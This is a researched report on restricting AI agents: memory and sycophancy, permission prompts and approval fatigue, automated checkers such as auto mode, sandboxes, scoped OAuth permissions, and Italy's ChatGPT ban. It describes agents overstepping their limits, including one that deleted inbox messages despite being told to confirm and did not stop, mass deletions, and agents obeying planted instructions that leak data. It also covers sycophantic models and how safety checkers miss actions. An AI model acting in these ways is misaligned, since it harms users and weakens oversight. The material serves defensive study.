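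OpenAI disables its newer memory system by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using that memory system. Switching off memory protects much less with the full-access email assistant, because the assistant can find many of the same details in the mailbox.

### Greater agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A stored profile of the user gives the model more to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students from 11 US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each, and then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

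In one study, five models gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an internet forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
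| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile may not be the whole cause, because the researchers supplied it along with an instruction to personalise the answer. They suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a developer might be able to keep the memory and change the instruction. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, also shows that the effect is not inevitable.

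Later work supports the finding that condensing conversations makes matters worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models, using invented conversations in which a user expresses a factual misconception. Models with a memory system deviated from the correct answer more than models that simply read the earlier conversations, and the step that extracts memories was a substantial cause. One plausible explanation is that extraction keeps the user's opinion but drops the discussion around it.

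In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the median failure rate for sycophancy was 97.8%, and even GPT-5.2 failed in 59% of cases, though the same automated selection inflated these rates. Disabling memory substantially reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, because models can be sycophantic without it. Even with no context, the models in Jain and colleagues' study took the user's side in 30% to 73% of answers (first column of the table).

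### What an assistant without memory loses

The most direct drawback of switching off memory is that the assistant can't use facts from earlier sessions. For *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the independent researchers Mishra and Mishra built tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance that depend on such facts. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay it in a later one. Software checked that the agent had no other way to find the amount in the later session.

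Without memory, the agent failed every task that depended on an earlier session, as the test's design guaranteed. With memory, it completed 55% to 100% of the simplest of these tasks. On tasks that needed nothing from earlier sessions, the agent without memory succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. The loss therefore depends on how much of a user's work continues from one session to the next. It is smaller if the user remembers to retype details such as the refund amount.

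Memory also causes errors, especially when facts change. In the hardest tasks, the user revised a fact in a later session, and the agent needed the latest version. GPT-4.1 mini's results varied with how the software stored memories.

| Type of memory | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| List of facts, with new values replacing old ones | 75–100% |
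| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% |
| List of facts plus search | 50–80% |
| Search for passages with similar meaning | 35–70% |

Search did badly because it returned old and new values together without indicating which was current. It supplied the latest value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Memory added little to the cost of simple customer-support tasks, where a session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the list of facts and $0.00126 with full transcripts.

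An agent without memory also repeats its mistakes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that extracts up to three short lessons from each of an agent's past runs and merges them into guidelines for later ones. The lessons concern recurring errors, such as mishandling a list that a service returns in several pages, or confusing two people or items. The right amount of memory depended on the model. One guideline made performance worse even though many separate lessons supported it, so a company would need to test such guidelines before relying on them.

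The clearest measurement from ordinary work comes from GitHub, which sells Copilot. Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports that developers in the company's trial merged 90% of the code changes the agent proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without. Positive feedback on the agent's code reviews rose by 2% with memory. A merge shows that someone accepted the code, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality. GitHub made memory the default for individual Pro and Pro+ plans in March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

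Long tasks need memory most, because a single context cannot hold everything the agent has done and learned. Current memory systems recover only part of that. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that they underperform on long records of agents' work because they fail to capture cause and effect and because similarity search loses information. High scores on recall tests may also overstate how useful a memory system is. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%. But *MemoryArena* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether better recall leads to better work on linked tasks. Mishra and Mishra's agent often held the right value and did not use it, which supports that doubt.

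### Partial limits

Filtering memories for relevance is an alternative to switching memory off, but it can also stop a model from using helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that compared the meaning of each memory with that of the question. At its strictest setting, intrusions of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But the model failed to use a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%, which is little better than having no memory. When a second model chose the memories instead, these failures rose only from 19% to 27%, but intrusions fell only to 31% and sycophancy barely changed.

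Telling the model to ignore memories by default suppressed the useful ones too. A more detailed prompt, with instructions to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never treat the user's opinions as fact, gave a somewhat better balance.

Products offer several other partial limits.

| Limit | What it keeps | What it loses | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one project | Background for the current job | Facts from other projects | Planted text spreading within the project |
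| Notes the user can inspect | All memories | The user's time | Harm from entries the user overlooks |
| Temporary chat with existing memories | Background from earlier sessions | Anything new from this session | Theft or misuse of existing memories |
| Temporary chat without memories | Help with the current request | All background | Harm within the session |
| Expiry | Recent or frequently used entries | Facts the user rarely needs | Harm from bad entries that stay in use |

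Yang and colleagues found that in four of the five memory systems they tested, text aimed at one kind of task also affected other kinds, though less often. Keeping a separate memory for each project would block that spread if the user kept banking and travel in different projects. GitHub similarly separates memories by repository, and only people with permission to change a repository can trigger a new memory about it.

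Letting users inspect an AI system's notes helps only to the extent that they can and do check them. OpenAI replaced its list of saved memories partly because the list often became stale and relied on users to update it, according to a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott. The newer system updates itself and shows the user a summary. OpenAI warns that this summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. The new system needs less upkeep, but users have a harder time confirming that a planted or unwanted entry is gone.

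OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users choose at the start whether a temporary chat can use existing memories. Either way, the chat creates no new memories unless the user saves it. Someone who wants ChatGPT to summarise an unfamiliar website could therefore use either kind to stop the website from planting memories, but only a chat without access to existing memories also prevents the website from reaching them.

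Expiry works well for facts that nobody needs any more, but less well for harmful entries that the agent keeps using. Copilot's 28-day timer may restart whenever the agent validates an entry and uses it. The agent can validate a fact about code by checking the lines it cites, but a false preference about forwarding invoices has no such lines to check. In Yang and colleagues' longer sequences, the effect of planted text faded over time with four of the memory systems, but an agent using Letta still obeyed it in about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later. An expiry date that use could not extend would remove such an entry, along with useful facts of the same age.

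## Does asking a person to approve each action keep an agent safe?

Permission prompts stop few dangerous actions once people are used to clicking through them without reading them. People refuse more bad actions when prompts are few and explain the consequences, but most products show many prompts that explain little.

### How a permission prompt works

When a tool call needs approval, the harness shows it to the user and runs the tool only if the user agrees. The harness enforces this limit, whereas an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

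Approval prompts are a common default because they take nothing away from the agent and don't require the developer to predict what each task will need. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this was workable because most users were developers, who could read the commands.

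Products differ in how often they ask for approval. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude asked about every call to a tool the user had added, while Codex asked only about actions it classed as high risk. ChatGPT and Claude both asked once when a user connected a service such as Gmail, and not again, so an email assistant connected this way could send a hundred messages after one approval.

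Approval prompts often give the user little information. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code is in that file.

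### Approval fatigue

Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older work. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs out of habit if they look like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of a warning depends strongly on its design.

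Users of coding agents seem to have the same habit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. However, they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous.

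Many users skip some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run, which in practice lets the agent do nearly anything.

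*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The study looked only at reports of damage, so it can't show how often agents damage files when users switch off approval prompts.

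Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants, so software that learned from a tired user's approvals would approve too much. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on the action's consequences, their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

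### A planted dangerous command

The largest test of whether people catch dangerous requests comes from Anthropic, which used it to justify replacing permission prompts in its own product. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

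The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of them. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, which are enough to calculate the full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, testers refused only 6 (right-hand column). Letting either testers or auto mode block a command would have raised the total stopped from 937, with auto mode alone, to 943.

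Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people at different points and don't track any one tester's attention over time. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue within the session can explain only part of the failure, because even early on the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, not understood the command, or not cared much what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs. The last possibility is a weakness of the study, because a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% on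 them, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. But a gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that auto mode would probably still do better than people who approve actions out of habit, even in a fairer test.

### Studies in which people refused more

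Two smaller studies found people more alert. Yan, who works independently of the companies that sell agents, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

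Several features of the study made this easier. Participants saw only 18 prompts, each written in plain language, and more than a third described something the user had not asked for. In real work, almost every prompt is harmless, so people learn to expect harmless ones. A user might also welcome some unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which participants approved 88% of the time.

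Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval prompt should show. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

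They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
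| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving the volunteers more information helped most. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows of the table is small enough to be due to chance. The volunteers also had reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were bad.

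The better prompts, which stated the consequence, took about twice as long to read as the short descriptions. At these speeds, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes instead of 27. A developer who already clicks through short prompts is unlikely to spend nearly an hour a day on longer ones, so informative prompts are practical only if the agent asks much less often.

### Letting software approve the routine actions

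Auto mode reduces the number of prompts by having a second AI model judge most of the risky actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs tools that only read files, and edits files inside the project folder, without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the checking model unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them.

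The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not influence the checker to make a bad decision. It removed the results because attackers hide instructions in them. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

The check runs in two stages. First, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at length before deciding. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

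Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version, based on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and 52 real overeager actions, such as a mass deletion after a vague request to tidy up.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. To see what this means in use, suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The full check would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions:

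*9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40*

It would miss about 2 of the 10 dangerous ones:

*10 × 0.17 ≈ 2*

It would therefore block about 48 actions, 8 of them dangerous. With the first stage alone, it would miss fewer than one dangerous action on average but block about 850 harmless ones. A person who refused dangerous commands at the testers' rate would miss between 8 and 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and would have to answer thousands of prompts.

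The number of dangerous actions here is invented. The 17% comes from only about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found that the checker usually detected the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly treated them as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who had switched off approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

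Later work with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, reduced the checker's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also stopped every attack in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. But Yan cites an outside stress test that found automated permission systems missed some cases in which an ambiguous request led the agent to exceed its authority.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version could stop a malicious software package whose instructions require developers to run it before testing their code. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

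Yan's study shows why the response to a flagged action matters. In one version, an AI model screened the 18 actions first and passed the ones it flagged to the participant for a decision. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the tasks required. Participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so asking a person lost almost half the benefit of the screening. Auto mode avoids this because it usually blocks a flagged action and lets the agent find another way.

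### More output, and a wider rollout

Fewer interruptions should also let an agent do more. Anthropic reports that, among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic.

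The 25% figure doesn't measure the effect of auto mode, because users chose whether to adopt it. A developer who already delegates a lot of work has the most to gain from fewer prompts, and would probably ship more code even without auto mode. One engineer in Vorwerck's account runs three or four sessions at once. Anthropic does not describe any adjustment for such differences. A fair test would assign auto mode to users at random. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

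The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But some careful users switch back to manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does this whenever a session touches live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more harm partly because they involve riskier tasks.

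Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week. Its published tests cover only Claude Code, so there is less evidence for the other apps, where users and tasks differ. Manual prompts may also work worse there. Anthropic says people who don't work in software shouldn't be expected to judge a shell command.

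### Sandboxes instead of prompts

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so the user has fewer actions to approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. Inside it, the agent can run commands without asking, but it can change files only in the current folder and connect only to approved servers. If a command tries to exceed these limits, Claude Code asks the user. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

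A sandbox also handles commands that nobody can judge from a single line, because the operating system applies the limits to every program that a command starts. The user doesn't need to know what is in "setup.py", because the script can't reach files or servers outside the boundary. The sandbox has to limit both file and network access. An agent with open network access could send out any private file it can read, and one that could change files anywhere might remove its network restriction.

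Sandboxes require maintenance because someone has to configure access to each new folder or server that a task needs. Some tasks also need access that the sandbox is meant to block. Isolation can interfere with other protections too. When Anthropic ran its office assistant, Claude Cowork, in a separate virtual machine, its customers' security software could not monitor activity inside it.

A sandbox does little to make the email assistant safer, because the assistant can't work without access to the mail service. Anthropic now treats approving a web domain as permitting everything the agent can do there, not just as marking the domain safe to visit.

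### Granting permissions in groups

For connected services, Zhu and colleagues propose asking the user to approve groups of related operations instead of single calls. Services such as Gmail already define these groups, called OAuth scopes. One scope might cover reading mail, and another reading, sending and deleting it. The researchers' system, MiniScope, sits between the agent and the service and holds the user's real login.

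The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it needs. An operation may belong to several groups, so MiniScope looks for the set of groups that covers the whole plan and has the smallest total size, where a group's size is the number of operations it allows. The user can refuse the chosen groups or allow them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope rejects any later call outside what the user has granted.

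In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about next week's event, and MiniScope requests read-only access. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds this to its plan, so MiniScope has to request permission to send and delete. An attentive user will notice the word "delete", but a tired one may approve both because they expect a request to send something.

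MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, using AI models to write the requests and play the user. The simulated user had to confirm about a quarter as often with MiniScope as with a separate permission for each operation. Once a user grants permission for a group of operations, MiniScope offers no protection within that group.

The method also found excessive permissions in products already in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only let users read mail, which required access to 32 operations, but it requested permissions for 50, including changing and deleting mail.

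Yan's results give reason to doubt that people will examine each prompt more carefully if they see fewer. A third group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because the group's own rules determined which actions it saw. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, though its members felt no less in control than the other participants.

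### What people should still review

Human approval is most useful when the person can judge what they are approving and a mistake would be hard to undo. People can judge plans, which may be why users reject so many of them. A developer who doesn't understand a command can still see that a plan includes changing the live database when the task concerns a test copy. Reading one plan also takes far less attention than answering dozens of approval prompts.

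Some actions need review when they happen. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Several customers in Vorwerck's account had set similar rules on their own. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each review of a colleague's code before Claude sends it. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode so that it does not approve messages to other people.

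A person who approves an agent's plan still needs to review the final step. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, a reviewer would have been right to approve a plan to send the auditor summary totals, but the agent later built the attachment from the wrong data. The email assistant could search, read and draft without asking, then stop for approval before sending an attachment or writing to someone new. The approval prompt should show the user's original instruction, the recipient and the source of the attachment's contents.

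## How much useful work do restrictions cost?

How much useful work a restriction prevents depends mainly on whether the agent can still finish its job, and on how much a person has to do when it can't. Benchmarks measure failed tasks fairly well but measure little of the time people spend. Two economists used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, but their main result changed when they studied more people.

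### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | How to measure it | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | Completion rate with and without the limit | A read-only assistant cannot decline a meeting |
| Human time | Minutes a person spends on steps the agent could have done | The user pastes each draft into a reply and sends it |
| Set-up and upkeep | Hours spent writing and correcting rules | An administrator keeps the list of approved recipients current |
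| Delay | Time between the agent being ready to act and the action | A finished reply waits overnight for approval |
| Unapproved use | Share of work that staff do with tools the employer has not allowed | An employee connects the mailbox to a personal AI account |

A well-chosen limit causes far fewer failed tasks than a poorly chosen one. PRISM removed most of an agent's tools and lowered its task completion rate by only about one percentage point, while a crude filter in ComplexMCP cut the success rate from 55.3% to 13.5%.

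In an office, a person usually has to finish the tasks that an agent can't. If the missing step is pressing "send", this may take the user ten seconds, even when the same limit drastically lowers the agent's benchmark score. A benchmark can also understate how much work a limit creates for the user. An agent that finishes every task gets full marks even if a person had to answer 40 permission prompts, unless somebody also records the time those answers took.

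The work of setting up a limit is easy to overlook because it happens before the agent starts. PRISM needed 512 sandbox runs on each benchmark before it could choose tools, and Risk-Aware Causal Gating needs someone to describe and label every tool. This work matters less when many people share a configuration, so a limit that is sensible for a company of 5,000 may not be worth setting up for one person.

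How much harm a delay does depends on the action. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion takes effect does its customers little harm, since few people urgently need data to be gone, but the same wait before answering a customer could lose the sale.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded. The ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

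*effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)*

This removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied it to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, which they reported as a fall of about 50% from the average of 2.4%. They found no significant effect over the next three business days.

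The 50% is a fragile number. The sample had 1,786 Italian users, of whom 54% listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to about 12 fewer people publishing a release each day:

*1,786 × 0.54 × 0.012 ≈ 12*

Given the margin of error, the true fall could plausibly have been between about 10% and 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation.

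In June 2024 the two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared the four working days after the ban with the same four weekdays a week earlier. Their main measure was now whether a user produced any output on a given day, and they also counted how often users closed an "issue", a reported bug or request. They split users by whether their GitHub accounts dated from before 2017.

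| Users | Average chance of any output in a day | Change after the ban (points) | Average chance of closing an issue | Change after the ban (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 | 1.4% | −0.5 |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.9% | −0.2 |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | 2.0% | −0.8 |

Overall, the ban had no significant effect on output. Experienced users closed fewer issues, a task the researchers treat as more routine. Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days, they were about 10% more likely to produce any output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, but the effect then shrank.

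Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite Kabir and colleagues, who found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and reported that users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But Kreitmeir and Raschky say ChatGPT may instead have distracted beginners, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

The difference between beginners and experienced users is less certain than their separate results suggest. On the main measure of output, it is only borderline statistically significant. Account age is also a rough guide to skill, because a programmer with 20 years' experience may have joined GitHub in 2018. The finding about accepted changes is stronger, and it remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

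*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. Kreitmeir and Raschky's figures make it unlikely that the chance of producing any output fell by more than about 4%, so both results can hold only if programmers worked on nearly as many days but got less done on each. Together, the three estimates suggest that the ban reduced output only slightly on average, if at all, and that the measured effect depends heavily on how researchers count output.

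### From a banned chatbot to a restricted agent

ChatGPT in early 2023 resembled the paste-only email assistant. It suggested text or code, and the user did everything else. The Italian studies therefore estimate how much useful work is lost when people go from a paste-only assistant to none. An employer in 2026 is more likely to be choosing between a full-access agent and a read-only one, and studies of the ban don't compare those two.

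The ban also left some AI help available, since GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard still worked in Italy. Current models make fewer of the errors that may have held beginners back, so the small gain for less experienced users may not recur. The studies cover only days, long enough to observe the disruption but too short to show what people would do under a permanent limit.

Two lessons apply more widely. An average can conceal opposite effects on different users, so a company that tests a restriction should report the results for new and experienced staff separately. A sudden restriction also disrupts work while people look for another way to do it. Kreitmeir and Raschky initially attributed the fall in releases to the time programmers spent getting round the ban. A company could avoid some of that disruption by announcing a limit in advance and providing an approved alternative.

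### Work that moves to unapproved tools

Italians started looking for ways round the ban almost at once, including virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs in Italy, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.52 above its expected level. Over the week it averaged 0.21 above that level. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found about 9% more users of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

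*Beyond Code* points out that these figures describe everyone online in Italy, not just programmers. A search also shows only that someone was interested. An anonymous survey of employees would measure unapproved use at work more directly, though people who fear discipline might still under-report it.

Circumvention makes the ban's effect harder to estimate. If a third of affected programmers had regained access in the first week, and the workaround had taken them no time, a measured loss of 8.7% would imply a loss of about 13% for the rest:

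*8.7% ÷ (1 − 1/3) ≈ 13%*

In reality the workaround took some time, so part of the measured loss may come from the search for access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky expect that people mainly used private devices and home networks when they got around the restriction with VPNs and Tor, because many organisations forbid these tools on their own machines. An employee who moves work to a private device or home network also moves it outside the employer's narrow logins, sandbox and records. For example, someone whose approved assistant can't read attachments might forward a contract to a personal account and paste it into an AI system the employer doesn't know about.

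A restriction can therefore increase total harm if enough work moves. Suppose that a company would have 10 harmful incidents a year with an approved full-access agent, 2 with a restricted one, and 20 if staff did all the work through personal accounts. If a share *c* of the work moves, the restricted policy leads to:

*2 × (1 − c) + 20 × c incidents*

This reaches 10 when *c* is about 44%. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what an employer would need to know. A little unapproved use doesn't make a restriction pointless, but with these numbers, even 10% of the work moving would raise incidents from the 2 the company thinks it has achieved to 3.8.

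Users also loosen limits inside approved products. Many switch off permission prompts in Claude Code, for example. Employers can manage this more easily than employees' use of personal accounts, because they can still restrict the login and keep the sandbox on.

### Studies of wider and narrower access

Most field studies and experiments compare some AI help with none. In an online experiment, Noy and Zhang randomly asked half of the participants to sign up for ChatGPT before a set of professional writing tasks. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky's summary, that half finished faster and wrote better than the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less experienced workers gained the most in customer support, the reverse of the pattern among Italian programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the difference to the task, since a beginner can use a good draft reply immediately but may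 not notice a bug in generated code.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also argues that agents may help less experienced developers a lot while giving experts no benefit or slowing them down, and that an average hides both effects. If so, less experienced developers would lose more than experts when an agent is restricted.

Most comparisons of more and less limited AI systems come from companies that sell them. Examples include GitHub's trial of memory for Copilot and Anthropic's figures on output under auto mode. Neither company measured how much longer a person takes to finish the work when an agent can read a system but not change it. To find out, an employer could randomly assign teams either read-only agents or agents that can also make changes, then record the completed work, the staff time and the damage.

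### Can restricted systems compete?

If restricted systems do much less useful work, competition may push people towards unrestricted ones regardless of the risk. AI safety writers were arguing about this long before language models could use email. In that debate, a "tool AI" is a whole system that only provides information, so "tool" doesn't mean a function that a model calls.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then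 reports the result, while an agent carries it out. He argued that programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they can keep the calculation and leave out the execution. He expected even very advanced AI to take this form by default.

Critics replied that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But he thought tool AI could change over time. For data collection, he suggested that developers could remove certain steps of human review once experience showed that those steps worked as intended.

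The essayist Gwern replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will win for two reasons. One is economic. Speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the remaining part takes up more of the total time, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time that a trading system takes to decide, then even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed:

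*maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original time that the person still takes*

As models get faster, the same restriction accounts for a larger share of the time a task takes. Suppose an agent works on a task for 50 minutes and a person spends 10 minutes approving and finishing it. Removing the person would save 17% of the total time. If a newer model does its part in 5 minutes, removing the person would save two-thirds of the total, so the employer has a much stronger reason to remove the approval step.

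Gwern gives chess as an example of where this can lead. Teams of a human and a computer once beat computers alone because the human chose well among the moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

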